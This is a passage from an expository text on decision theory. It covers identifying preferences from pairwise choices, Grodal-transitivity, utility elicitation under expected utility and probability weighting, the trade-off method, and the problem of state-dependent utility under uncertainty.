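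The relation has to be open, which means that if x dominates y, any option close enough to x dominates any option close enough to y. Every option must also have other options arbitrarily near it that dominate it, and others that it dominates. Finally, the preferences must satisfy a weak form of transitivity:

if x ≽ y ≻ z ≽ w, then x ≽ w.

Chambers and colleagues call this Grodal-transitivity, after Grodal's 1974 paper *A note on the space of preference relations*. If the domain satisfies assumption 1, the class of all strictly monotone, Grodal-transitive preferences satisfies assumption 2.

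Ordinary transitivity implies Grodal-transitivity, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose Ruth can't taste a difference of 0.02 or less in the strength of a curry, and prefers the hotter curry whenever she can taste a difference. She is indifferent between 0.50 and 0.52, and between 0.52 and 0.54, but strictly prefers 0.54 to 0.50. Her indifference isn't transitive, but her preference is Grodal-transitive.

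Strict preference, however, must be transitive. Suppose a ≻ b and b ≻ c, but c ≽ a. Then c ≽ a ≻ b ≽ b, so Grodal-transitivity gives c ≽ b, which contradicts b ≻ c.

A preference with such a threshold isn't locally strict, because all strengths close to 0.50 are tied with each other. To exclude such preferences, the analyst needs dominance between options that are very close together. Suppose she studies sums of money and assumes only that people strictly prefer one sum to another if it is more than 10 dollars larger. This dominance relation is open, but no sum dominates another within 10 dollars of it. Her assumption allows both someone who always prefers more money and someone who is indifferent to differences of 10 dollars or less but happens to take the larger sum anyway. Both make the same choices, so the analyst can never tell them apart.

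When dominance can rank alternatives that are arbitrarily close together, local strictness follows. Suppose x ≽ y. Choose x′ near x that dominates it, and y′ near y that y dominates, so that x′ ≻ x and y ≻ y′. If y′ ≽ x′, then y′ ≽ x′ ≻ x ≽ y, and Grodal-transitivity gives y′ ≽ y, which contradicts y ≻ y′. So x′ ≻ y′, as local strictness requires.

Requiring the dominance relation to be open makes the class of strictly monotone preferences closed. Suppose plans consist of one payment now and one in a year, and a plan dominates another if it pays at least as much at both dates and more at one. Then 100 dollars now and 60 later dominates 100 now and 50 later, but reducing the first payment of the better plan by any amount, however small, breaks the dominance, so the relation isn't open. Preferences that rank plans by the payment now plus 1/k of the payment later are strictly monotone for every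 k. As k grows, they converge to a preference that depends only on the payment now. This limit is indifferent between the two plans, so it isn't strictly monotone, and the class isn't closed. If a plan must instead pay more at both dates to dominate another, the limit preference is also strictly monotone, and the problem disappears.

### Transitive estimates with an intransitive limit

Chambers and colleagues use Grodal-transitivity because a limit of transitive preferences may not be transitive. Suppose x ≽ y and y ≽ z in the limit. Late estimates then rank an option near x at least as high as an option near y, and an option near y at least as high as an option near z. But the two options near y may differ. If the estimates rank the one in the second comparison strictly above the one in the first, transitivity doesn't imply that the option near x is at least as good as the option near z,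 and x may be worse than z in the limit.

Grodal's condition requires that x ≽ w whenever x ≽ y ≻ z ≽ w. Suppose this chain holds in the limit. Because y ≻ z is strict, late estimates rank every option near y strictly above every option near z. They also rank some option near x at least as high as one near y, and some option near z at least as high as one near w. By Grodal's condition, they then rank the option near x at least as high as the one near w, so x ≽ w in the limit.

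Chambers and colleagues adapt Grodal's example of the problem to pairwise choices. Ruth chooses among bundles of two goods, rice and beans. Her indifference curves look ordinary, except that a family of them all pass through the bundle with half a kilo of each good. She is indifferent between this bundle and every bundle on any of those curves. She ranks all other bundles by which one lies on the higher curve.

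For instance, one curve could pass through the bundle with 0.25 kilos of rice and 1 kilo of beans, and a lower one through the bundle with 0.25 kilos of rice and 0.75 kilos of beans. Ruth strictly prefers the bundle with more beans, but she is indifferent between either bundle and one with half a kilo of rice and half a kilo of beans.

Suppose the analyst's list never includes the bundle with half a kilo of each. After any finite number of questions, some small disc around that bundle contains no tested bundle. The analyst can redraw the curves inside the disc so that they pass close to each other without meeting. The redrawn preference is transitive and strictly monotone, and it fits all the answers. As the list grows, the disc shrinks and the redrawn preferences converge to Ruth's intransitive preference.

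Recovery still succeeds here, because the estimates converge to the correct preference. But an analyst who believes that Ruth is transitive could find a transitive preference that fits at every stage, and would never learn from a finite set of answers that Ruth isn't. The mistake is limited, because a limit of transitive preferences always has transitive strict preferences. Only indifference can be intransitive, and every compact set still has a best option.

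The analyst can guarantee a transitive limit by putting Lipschitz bounds on how fast utility changes. She chooses two positive numbers a < b and admits only preferences represented by a utility function that rises by between a·t and b·t when the amount of any one good rises by t and the others stay the same. Setting the utility of the empty bundle to 0 doesn't affect the preferences, and it makes the set of these functions compact. The limit preference then has a utility function with the same bounds, so it is transitive.

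Grodal's example shows how the bounds prevent the trouble. Raising the quantity of beans from 0.75 to 1 kilo adds at least 0.25a to utility, so the two curves differ in utility by at least that much. Two bundles that differ by at most d kilos in each good differ in utility by at most 2bd. Any bundle on one curve must therefore differ from any bundle on the other by at least a/(8b) kilos in at least one good, but the redrawn curves come closer together than any such limit.

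The analyst has to choose a and b before seeing any answers, and if she sets them too close together, she may exclude Ruth's true preference. When she has no good reason to choose particular bounds, Chambers and colleagues see no harm in using the broader Grodal-transitive class. If Ruth's preference is transitive, the estimates converge to it even if none of them is transitive.

### Identification in other decision problems

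The proof first establishes identification by showing that complete pairwise data are consistent with at most one locally strict preference. It then uses closedness to extend this result to large finite data.

Gorno gives joint conditions for identification in a more general framework than pairwise choice and applies them to several standard settings. He takes a person's behaviour on a given collection of decision problems as known, whereas Chambers and colleagues study what happens to the estimates as the collection grows.

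### Fewer questions for narrower classes

One objection to the 2021 theorem is that nobody can ask a dense set of questions. Even a coarse grid, with five goods and ten possible quantities of each, has 100,000 bundles and almost 5 billion pairs, which is too many to ask about.

Density is necessary only for unlimited accuracy. For any tolerance the analyst chooses, the theorem's assumptions imply that some finite number of questions from her list is enough, whatever Ruth answers. If no number were enough, then at every stage some set of answers would fit two preferences further apart than the tolerance. Because P is compact, some of these pairs would converge to two different members of P that both fitted one complete set of answers, which the first part of the proof rules out. But she can't work out the number from this argument, and for a broad class it may be far more questions than anyone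 would be willing to answer.

The analyst can ask fewer questions if she assumes that Ruth's preference belongs to a narrower class. Chambers and colleagues note that if Ruth maximizes expected utility, the analyst can learn her whole preference over lotteries from questions about a small region of them. They also mention homothetic preferences over bundles, where multiplying both bundles by the same number never changes their ranking, so the analyst has to learn only one indifference curve. In both cases the questions must still be dense in the smaller set of options.

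With a narrow class, it also helps to choose each question based on earlier answers. One principle that *Modeling the Modeler* (Payró and Piermont, 2024) proposes for an analyst deciding which experiments to run is that an experiment's value should depend only on what it might reveal. In the class with favourite strengths, a pair reveals only which side of its midpoint p lies on, so the analyst does best to choose pairs whose midpoint halves the interval of values that still fit. Ten such questions narrow p to an interval of about 0.001, while comparing every pair of hundredths takes 4,950 questions and still leaves an interval of 0.005 in Ruth's case.

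The ten questions are efficient because the analyst has assumed that people dislike too much chilli exactly as much as too little. Since some value of p fits any ten answers, they can't disprove this assumption. Suppose a customer's favourite strength is 0.3, but he minds a curry that is too mild twice as much as one that is too hot by the same amount. If the two strengths in each pair are close together, the ten questions lead to a correct estimate of about 0.3. The analyst then predicts that he will pick 0.15 over 0.5, because 0.15 is closer to his favourite. He will actually pick 0.5, but she will discover this only if she asks a question whose answer her estimate already predicts.

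## Comparisons of lotteries

When options are lotteries, the narrow class economists use most often is expected utility. If Ruth maximizes expected utility, the analyst can turn her ordinal choices between lotteries into a cardinal measure of how good the prizes are to her.

Suppose there are three prizes, A, B and C, such as places at three schools. If the analyst offers Ruth only the prizes themselves, he or she can ask just three questions. Ruth's answers reveal that she ranks A above B and B above C, but not whether B is almost as good as A or hardly better than C.

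To find out which, the analyst offers Ruth either B for certain or a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Let Ruth's utilities be 1 for A, 0.62 for B and 0 for C. The lottery's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so Ruth takes the lottery if p is above 0.62 and takes B if p is below it. The analyst doesn't know this threshold, so she starts with p = 0.5 and halves the remaining interval with each question.

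| p | Ruth's pick | Utility of B lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | the lottery | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | the lottery | 0.5 and 0.625 |
| 0.5625 | B | 0.5625 and 0.625 |

If there are more prizes, the analyst can place each of them in the same way between the best and the worst.

The analyst chose the numbers 1 and 0, but Ruth's choices determine that the gap between C and B is 62 per cent of the gap between C and A on any scale. This proportion describes how she trades chances of one prize against chances of another. It doesn't imply that a place at B would make her 62 per cent as happy as a place at A.

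### Recovery under expected utility

With d prizes, a lottery is a list of probabilities p = (p₁, …, p_d), and an expected-utility preference comes from a list of utilities v = (v₁, …, v_d). Ruth ranks p at least as high as q exactly when v·p ≥ v·q, where v·p = v₁p₁ + … + v_d p_d. Many lists represent the same preference, so Chambers and colleagues choose the one whose entries add up to zero and whose squares add up to one. Ruth's utilities of 1, 0.62 and 0 become about 0.644, 0.112 and −0.756. Total indifference is the only preference without such a list, because equal utilities that add up to zero are all zero, so their squares can't add up to one. They exclude it from the class.

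With three prizes, the normalized lists form a circle, which is compact because it is closed and bounded. The circle passes through all six strict orders of the prizes but doesn't come near total indifference, because the utilities can't all shrink towards zero. No sequence of preferences from this class can therefore converge to total indifference, unlike the estimates of Ruth's taste in curry.

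The preferences are also locally strict. Suppose Ruth ranks p at least as high as q. Since she isn't indifferent among all lotteries, she strictly prefers some lottery p* to another lottery q*. We can mix a small probability of p* into p and the same probability of q* into q. She strictly prefers the first mixture to the second, and both can be as close to p and q as we like. The class therefore satisfies the conditions of the recovery theorem.

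Normalization prevents the problem described in the previous section, where estimates of a preference converge but the utility functions that represent them don't. Each preference in the class here has exactly one normalized list of utilities, and Chambers and colleagues show that two preferences are close exactly when their lists are close. So if the analyst's estimates approach Ruth's preference, the three estimated utilities also approach Ruth's.

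The theorem does not require people to rank the prizes the same way, so it covers lotteries over schools, where assuming a shared ranking would be unreasonable.

The analyst also doesn't need to offer every kind of lottery. The lotteries over three prizes form a triangle with the sure prizes at its corners, and an expected-utility maximizer's indifference curves are parallel straight lines in it. The analyst can therefore learn their direction from choices between lotteries in any small region of the triangle.

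Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Ruth prefers school B to a coin toss between schools A and C, but can offer only lotteries that give each school a chance of roughly one third. The researcher offers a choice between equal chances of all three and a second lottery that moves 5 percentage points from A and 5 from C to B. If u is Ruth's utility, she prefers the second lottery exactly when 0.10 × u(B) is greater than 0.05 × u(A) + 0.05 × u(C), which is also when she prefers B to the coin toss. In general, Chambers and colleagues allow questions from any closed, convex region with the full dimension of the space of lotteries, which rules out a line when there are three schools. If every lottery gave B a chance of one third and they differed only in how they split the rest between A and C, Ruth's answers would reveal only how she ranks A and C.

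Small regions have disadvantages, however. The two lotteries above differ in utility by 0.012, a tenth of the difference between B and the coin toss, so Ruth is more likely to pick the wrong one if she is careless. Her answers also can't show whether her indifference curves remain straight and parallel in the rest of the triangle.

### Assuming only that more money is better

For money prizes, the analyst can drop expected utility and assume instead that everybody likes better chances of larger sums. Chambers and colleagues use a dominance relation called strict first-order stochastic dominance. Order the prizes from smallest to largest. Lottery p strictly dominates q if

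p₁ + … + pₖ < q₁ + … + qₖ for every k from 1 to d − 1.

In words, for every sum except the largest, p gives a smaller chance of getting that sum or less.

Dominance has to be strict here because ordinary dominance, which allows some of the inequalities to be ties, isn't an open relation. Suppose the prizes are 0, 40 and 100 dollars. Lottery P gives them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and lottery Q with 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. P is better for anyone who likes money, and it dominates Q in the ordinary sense. But both lotteries give nothing with probability 0.2, and if we raise that probability in P to 0.201, P no longer dominates Q even in the ordinary sense.

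This causes the same problem as it did with payment plans. In a sequence of people who prefer 100 dollars to 40 by margins that shrink to zero, everyone strictly prefers P to Q, but the limit preference ranks P and Q equally. The limit preference therefore violates ordinary dominance but satisfies strict dominance.

Chambers and colleagues also leave out lotteries that give at least one prize zero probability. Their theorem requires every option to have others nearby that dominate it, and if 100 dollars is the largest prize, no lottery dominates getting it for certain. If every prize has a positive probability, we can always improve a lottery slightly by moving a little probability from each smaller prize to the largest.

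With these restrictions, recovery holds for every preference that is Grodal-transitive and respects strict dominance. This class overlaps with the expected-utility class, but neither contains the other. An expected-utility maximizer who prefers 40 dollars to 100 violates dominance, while someone who prefers more money can meet both conditions without maximizing expected utility. The analyst needs more questions than under expected utility because indifference curves can now bend, so choices in a small region no longer determine preferences elsewhere.

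The extra generality seems useful in experiments on budgets rather than pairs. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2023), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, reanalysed three experiments, each with over 1,000 subjects who bought payments that depended on chance. Many subjects chose consistently with some utility function but were far from maximizing expected utility. An expected-utility formula would therefore be the wrong model for estimating their attitudes to risk, even though their choices were consistent. Some subjects even violated stochastic dominance, so the wider class doesn't fit everyone either.

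### When people weight probabilities

Probability weighting is a well-studied departure from expected utility. Suppose Ruth gives the better of two prizes a weight w(p) when its probability is p, and gives the worse prize the remaining weight, 1 − w(p). The function w is strictly increasing, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. If w(p) = p for every p, she maximizes expected utility.

In the earlier choice between B and a chance p of A, the lottery is worth w(p) × 1 + (1 − w(p)) × 0 = w(p), so Ruth switches from B to the lottery at the probability that satisfies w(p) = u(B). If she switches at 0.62, the analyst learns that the weight Ruth gives to a probability of 0.62 equals her utility for B, but not what either number is. Ruth may have a utility of 0.62 for B and weight every probability at its stated value, or she may have a utility of 0.48 and give a probability of 0.62 a weight of 0.48, and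 her answers would be the same at every p in both cases.

The second version is quite realistic. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a formula for the weights in 1992:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Abdellaoui (2000), in *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, measured how people weight probabilities when the outcomes are money. Bleichrodt and Pinto, in *A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function in Medical Decision Analysis*, report that γ = 0.60 fits his results for gains, and that three other studies of gains gave values between 0.56 and 0.71. With γ = 0.60, a probability of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.13, 0.62 gets about 0.48, and 0.95 gets 0.78. The weighting curve has an inverse-S shape because people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

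If the prizes are $100, $48 and $0, someone with these weights whose utility is proportional to money will switch at about 0.62. An analyst who assumes expected utility will wrongly conclude that this person's utility for money is strongly curved.

Transforming each probability separately can make a worse lottery look better when there are more than two prizes. Suppose one lottery offers a 10 per cent chance of 100 dollars, and another offers a 5 per cent chance of 100 dollars and a further 5 per cent chance of 99. Both pay nothing otherwise. The first lottery is better, but the formula gives its prize a weight of 0.19 and gives the second lottery's two prizes a weight of 0.13 each, or 0.26 in total, so the second looks better. Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin developed in 1981, avoids this by giving each prize the weight of the probability of getting that prize or better, minus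 the weight of the probability of getting something better. The prize of 99 dollars then has a weight of only w(0.10) − w(0.05), or about 0.05, and the first lottery has a slightly higher value.

These preferences respect strict stochastic dominance if w is continuous and more money has a higher utility. The analyst can therefore still recover Ruth's ranking of money lotteries from enough pairwise choices. But to explain that ranking, the analyst needs to separate the utilities from the weights, and comparisons of B with chances of A and C aren't enough for that.

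### The trade-off method

*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) proposed a way to measure utility whatever the probability weights are. Ruth compares two lotteries with the same probability p, instead of comparing a sure prize with a lottery.

The analyst fixes two reference sums, r and R, with r smaller than R, and a starting sum x₀ larger than both. One lottery pays x₀ with probability p and R otherwise. The other pays some larger sum x₁ with probability p and only r otherwise. The analyst varies x₁ until Ruth is indifferent, which means that the gain from x₀ to x₁ exactly makes up for the loss from R to r. Writing w for w(p), we have

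w·u(x₁) + (1 − w)·u(r) = w·u(x₀) + (1 − w)·u(R),

and therefore

w·[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − w)·[u(R) − u(r)].

This equation alone doesn't reveal anything about utility, because w and u(R) − u(r) are both unknown. But the analyst can now use x₁ as the new starting sum and find the x₂ that makes Ruth indifferent again, with the same p, r and R. This gives

w·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − w)·[u(R) − u(r)].

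The right-hand sides are identical, and w is positive, so u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀). Repeating the procedure produces a sequence of sums equally spaced in utility. If the sequence stops at x₄, the analyst can set u(x₀) = 0 and u(x₄) = 1, which gives x₁, x₂ and x₃ utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

Suppose Ruth's utility for x dollars is √x, the reference sums are 0 and 4 dollars, and x₀ is 100. If she gives p a weight of 0.5, her answers are 144, 196 and 256. If she gives it a weight of 0.4, they are 169, 256 and 361. Her utility rises in equal steps in both sequences, by 2 each time in the first and by 3 in the second, and the analyst doesn't have to know the weight to conclude that the steps are equal.

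The weight must be the same in every question, though. Under rank-dependent utility, the weight depends on whether the prize with probability p is the better or the worse one, so the x's must all lie above the reference sums or all lie below them. The analyst also shouldn't mix gains with losses, because people may weight the two differently. But Ruth doesn't need to know p, so the method also works for bets on events with unknown probabilities.

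Wakker and Deneffe suggest checking the answers with a second pair of reference sums. When Ruth gives p a weight of 0.5, reference sums of 1 and 9 dollars also lead from 100 to 144. They should then lead from 144 to 196, as the old ones did. If they don't, either Ruth has made a mistake or her preference doesn't have the assumed form.

The analyst can find each indifference point from pairwise choices, by raising or lowering x₁ until Ruth's pick changes. Because later questions depend on earlier answers, an error in x₁ affects all the sums that follow. If Ruth might receive one of the lotteries for real, she also benefits from exaggerating x₁, because it becomes a prize in the next question. Allais's method avoided this incentive because the list of pairs didn't depend on her answers.

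### Life-years and money

Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on 54 economics students, psychology students and medical residents, who imagined that they had one of two diseases and had to choose an operation before knowing which. One operation gave 5 years of life with the first disease and 6 with the second. The other gave 2 years with the first disease, and the subjects stated how many years it would have to give with the second to be equally good. Each subject's answer replaced the 6 years in the next question, and so on for four steps. To test the method under difficult conditions, the experimenters did not give exact probabilities for the diseases.

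They dropped nine subjects who couldn't answer or whose answers were incomplete or inconsistent, and four for whom no number of years was enough in the last question. For the other 41, the average answers were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The steps grow from 5.3 years to 8.4, so an extra year adds less utility the longer the life already is. The last step was longer than the one before it for 20 subjects and shorter for only two.

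Twenty of the subjects then answered questions like those about A, B and C. For each of the durations x₁, x₂ and x₃, they stated the probability at which a gamble between living x₄ years and living 6 years would be as good as living that duration for certain, where the probability is that of living x₄ years. The three durations have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so an expected-utility maximizer would state those probabilities.

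In a second experiment, 42 finance researchers and economics students answered questions about investments that depended on an election. Wakker and Deneffe analysed the trade-off answers of 36 of them, and 35 also gave probabilities. The table compares the average answers from both experiments with the predictions of expected utility and of the Tversky–Kahneman formula with γ = 0.60.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
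|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Life-years, average answer | 0.535 | 0.698 | 0.875 |
| Money, average answer | 0.358 | 0.563 | 0.793 |
| Weighting with γ = 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.93 |

All six averages are significantly above the expected-utility predictions. An analyst who took the life-year answers at face value would give x₁ a utility of 0.535, more than double the trade-off value, and would conclude that utility is much more curved for life-years than for money. But in the trade-off answers, the average positions of x₁, x₂ and x₃ on a scale from x₀ to x₄ did not differ significantly between life-years (0.227, 0.458 and 0.695) and money (0.238, 0.475 and 0.730). Wakker and Deneffe conclude that the subjects' extra caution about life-years came from larger departures from expected utility.

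Probability weighting of the usual shape can't explain all of these departures. It predicts an answer below 0.25 for x₁, because people who overweight small probabilities should accept a smaller chance, but the averages were well above 0.25 in both experiments. Wakker and Deneffe suggest a second cause, scale compatibility, in which people who must answer with a probability pay more attention to probabilities and so dislike the risk more. Offering a series of choices instead may not solve this, because Bleichrodt and Pinto note that other researchers have found the same effect when each choice depends on the last, as it did in the analyst's search for the utility of B.

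The answers in both experiments were hypothetical, and experimenters cannot give subjects extra years of life. The claim that the trade-off values are correct also rests on the theory, since there is no independent measure of utility to compare them with.

### Measuring the weights

Once the analyst knows the utilities, they can use the question that couldn't measure the utility of B to measure probability weighting. Abdellaoui first used the trade-off method to find sums x₀ to xₖ that are equally spaced in utility. He then looked for the probability p at which a person is indifferent between xⱼ for certain and a lottery that pays xₖ with probability p and x₀ otherwise. If utility is scaled from 0 at x₀ to 1 at xₖ, the utility of xⱼ is j/k, so w(p) = j/k. This gives points on each person's weighting curve without assuming a formula for the curve or for utility. He found that utility was concave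 for gains and convex for losses.

Bleichrodt and Pinto ran a similar experiment on life-years with 51 economics students in Barcelona, interviewing them individually in two sessions two weeks apart. The reference durations were 45 and 55 years, and the sequence began at 0 and had six steps, so the x's had to stay below the reference durations. To avoid scale compatibility, Bleichrodt and Pinto had the students adjust a number of years, never a probability, in both stages. If Ruth would accept losing one step of utility on the worse outcome to gain two on the better one, then 2w = 1 − w, and the better outcome has a weight of one third.

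The most common curve among the students was an inverse S. Bleichrodt and Pinto generally found higher weights than studies of money had, the opposite of what the probability answers in Wakker and Deneffe's experiments would imply. The way the analyst asks may explain some of the difference Wakker and Deneffe found between life-years and money. In any case, it would be risky to measure someone's weights for money and use them to correct answers about health or schools.

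With three schools, the analyst can't use the trade-off method as it stands, because there is no slightly better version of B to offer. But she can adjust probabilities instead. Let s be the chance of A, and t the chance of getting either A or B. Under rank-dependent utility, with u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, a lottery is worth

(1 − u(B))·w(s) + u(B)·w(t).

Suppose the analyst raises s from 0.1 to 0.2 in one lottery and finds the increase in t, starting from 0.3, that makes up for it in the other. She then finds the further increase in t that makes up for the same change in s. Both increases in t must add the same amount to w(t), because each makes up for the same increase in s. She can conclude this without knowing u(B). By using smaller values of s, she can cover almost the whole scale of probabilities in equal steps of weight. If Ruth is indifferent between B and a 0.62 chance of A, the analyst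 can then look up the weight of 0.62, which is the utility of B.

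## Comparisons under unknown probabilities

In every lottery so far, the analyst told Ruth the probabilities. When she chooses between bets on the weather, she has to estimate them herself, so her choice depends on what she believes as well as what she likes. Pairwise choices alone can't separate her beliefs from her preferences, however many the analyst collects.

A bet on the weather is an example of an act. In Leonard Savage's 1954 framework, an act gives a single consequence in each state, while in Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann's 1963 framework, it gives a lottery with known probabilities in each state. If the two possible states are rain and sun tomorrow, "100 dollars if it rains, otherwise nothing" is an act in both frameworks, and "a coin toss for 100 dollars if it rains, otherwise nothing" is an act in Anscombe and Aumann's.

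Ruth maximizes subjective expected utility if she ranks acts f by

V(f) = π(rain)·u(f(rain)) + π(sun)·u(f(sun)),

where π is her own probability for each state. If f pays a lottery in some state, u is the lottery's expected utility.

The analyst can measure π with the method that placed school B between A and C, provided that 100 dollars is worth as much to Ruth on a rainy day as on a sunny one. She offers Ruth either a bet that pays 100 dollars if it rains or a lottery that pays 100 dollars with a known probability p, and varies p until Ruth's choice changes. With u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, the bet is worth π(rain) and the lottery is worth p, so the value of p at which Ruth switches is her probability of rain.

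### Trading probability against scale

Perhaps Ruth spends her money on outings and has less use for it in the rain. Her utility is then state-dependent. In the simplest case, each state multiplies u by its own scale k:

V(f) = π(rain)·k(rain)·u(f(rain)) + π(sun)·k(sun)·u(f(sun)).

Probability and scale affect the value of an act only through their product. If Ruth gives rain and sun a probability of 0.5 each, and both scales are 1, each product is 0.5. Each product is also 0.5 if she gives rain a probability of 0.8 and sun 0.2, with scales of 0.625 and 2.5. Both descriptions give every act the same value, so they predict the same pick from every pair. They also predict the same switching point, p = 0.5, when the analyst tries to measure π.

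Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives the general method. The analyst picks any positive number a(s) for each state s, divides the utility in that state by a(s), multiplies the state's probability by a(s), and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Choosing 1.6 for rain and 0.4 for sun turns the description with even odds into the other one. With other choices, the analyst can attribute to Ruth any probability of rain strictly between 0 and 1.

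If Ruth enjoys sunshine for its own sake, that adds the same amount to the value of every act and cancels out of every comparison. The problem arises only if the value of extra money to her depends on the weather.

Prices would not help either. Echenique explains that if someone buys equal numbers of dollars payable if it rains and dollars payable if it is sunny, we can infer her beliefs from the price ratio, because the marginal utilities of equal sums cancel. But they cancel only if an extra dollar is worth the same to her in both states.

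An analyst who wants only to predict Ruth's bets may not need to separate her probabilities from her utilities. Baccelli notes that the products of the two are enough to predict much of the behaviour that interests economists. But they are not enough to predict how Ruth will bet after somebody tells her the odds. Suppose that her utility is proportional to money, and that a forecaster she trusts announces a 0.5 chance of rain. If she already believed this, she will go on exchanging one rain dollar for one sun dollar. If she had believed 0.8, a rain dollar now has a weight of 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.3125 and a sun dollar a weight of 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, so she will give up four rain dollars for one sun dollar.

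Health insurance raises the same difficulty. A customer who buys generous cover may think illness is likely or expect to need money more when ill, and accurate statistics about illness would affect her purchases differently in the two cases. Mononen warns that assuming state-independent utility in such situations can lead to wrong beliefs and predictions.

### Mr Smith's bets

Savage's representation uses one utility function for all states, which selects the description with even odds and discards the other. Aumann (1987) challenged this in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. His example, as Baccelli develops it, concerns Mr Smith, a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. She would like to know what he really thinks of her chances. A decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome, but money may have a quite different value to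 him if she dies.

Savage replied that the example misdescribes the consequences. Mr Smith receives either "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded" or "50 dollars and the operation has failed", and he can value these differently without his utility function depending on the state. But Savage's theory requires a ranking of all assignments of consequences to states, including one that gives Mr Smith "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. Baccelli also objects that the redescription rules out state-dependent utility by construction, although insurance economists find the idea useful.

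Savage's axioms exclude some kinds of state-dependence, so bets can sometimes reveal the problem. Baccelli considers four ways Mr Smith might react to his wife's death. In each, x dollars have a utility of x if she lives.

| Reaction | Utility of x dollars if she dies | His probability that she lives | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious | √x | 1/2 | The likelier event depends on the stakes |
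| Ascetic | −x | 2/3 | An impossible event is likelier than her death |
| Devastated | constant | 1/2 | Her death has probability 0 |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | She lives with probability 2/3 |

Suppose the cautious husband assigns probability 0.1 to the operation succeeding in under an hour. He values a bet that pays 100 dollars on this event at 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the same bet on his wife's death at 0.5 × √100 = 5. If the bets pay 9 dollars instead, the values are 0.9 and 1.5, so his preference reverses. Savage's axioms forbid this reversal, so an analyst who observes it can tell that something is wrong. The axioms also forbid the ascetic's bets.

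The devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy all the axioms, so the analyst finds no irregularity and reports a probability that neither man holds. The probability in Savage's theorem is unique only if the analyst chooses to use the same utility function in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that this uniqueness isn't based on choices, and that Savage's probabilities therefore don't give Bayesian statistics a behavioural foundation.

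### Evidence beyond bets

Several economists have looked for further data that would settle the matter. Jacques Drèze, who had Aumann's and Savage's letters published, began in 1961 by considering people who can influence the event they bet on. In his example, an archer receives one sum if he hits the target and another if he misses, and the analyst varies the sums until the archer no longer cares whether he hits. The two sums then have equal utility in their respective states. Repeating this at other stakes shows how the two utility scales compare, which no bet on an event outside his control can show. The method does not apply to Mr Smith, who cannot influence the operation, or to Ruth, who cannot influence the weather.

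Edi Karni and David Schmeidler instead used hypothetical preferences. The analyst asks Ruth to rank lotteries over combinations of weather and money, with a stated probability for each combination, so that her own beliefs play no part. If she would trade four rain dollars for one sun dollar at imagined even odds, her scales for rain and sun are in the ratio 1 to 4. Her actual bets show that probability times scale is the same for both, so her probabilities must be in the ratio 4 to 1, or 0.8 for rain and 0.2 for sun. The method would also identify the downhearted husband's beliefs. It can't fully identify the devastated husband's, but it can establish that he ignores his wife's death when betting because money would then mean nothing to him, not because he thinks her death is impossible.

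Ruth can say what she would do with other beliefs, but an experimenter can't make her hold them, so her answers aren't choices in the ordinary sense. Some of the comparisons are even further from ordinary choice, because the two lotteries give different probabilities of rain, and nobody chooses between options while believing two different things. Baccelli accepts this limitation and argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choice. That seems right for bets on events nobody can influence, as long as the only data are single picks. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) later disputes the common view that the problem can be solved only when people can influence the uncertainty.

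Analysts can also observe how often people choose each option as their information varies. Lu (2019) shows in *Bayesian Identification* that choice frequencies under two information treatments, one strictly more informative than the other, identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities. One treatment is enough if the analyst knows how the signals relate to the states.

An example suggests why choice frequencies help. Ruth privately sees a forecast that is right nine times out of ten, whether the day turns out rainy or sunny, and then bets on rain or sun. In both of the earlier descriptions she follows the forecast. If her probability of rain is 0.5, she expects a forecast of rain half the time. If it is 0.8, she expects one with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. So if the forecasts arrive as often as she expects, the analyst can tell which description is correct from the share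 of days on which she bets on rain. If Ruth is wrong about how often it rains, that share reflects the climate and not her beliefs.

### The right preference with a useless utility

If the analyst accepts state-independent utility, Ruth's preference under subjective expected utility has a unique π and a u that is unique up to its zero point and unit. Chambers and colleagues (2023) show that this uniqueness doesn't guarantee that the analyst's utilities converge to Ruth's.

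In their example, the analyst has the right preference from the start and only needs to write down a utility function for it at each stage. She keeps the correct beliefs π. At stage k, she divides Ruth's utility function by k and adds a constant βₖ that makes the squares of the utilities add up to one. For prizes of $0, $40 and $100 with utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1, this gives the following numbers.

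| Stage k | 0 dollars | 40 dollars | 100 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.128 | 0.472 | 0.872 |
| 10 | 0.523 | 0.583 | 0.623 |
| 100 | 0.572 | 0.578 | 0.582 |
| Limit | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

Every numbered row represents Ruth's preference exactly. In each, the utility of 40 dollars lies 60 per cent of the way from the utility of 0 dollars to that of 100 dollars. The limit represents total indifference, which is equally consistent with any belief about the weather.

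The analyst was free to choose a zero point and a unit, and her rule about squares restricted only one combination of them. The normalization for lotteries over schools also made the utilities add up to zero, which prevented the drift towards a constant.

### Fixing the ends of the scale

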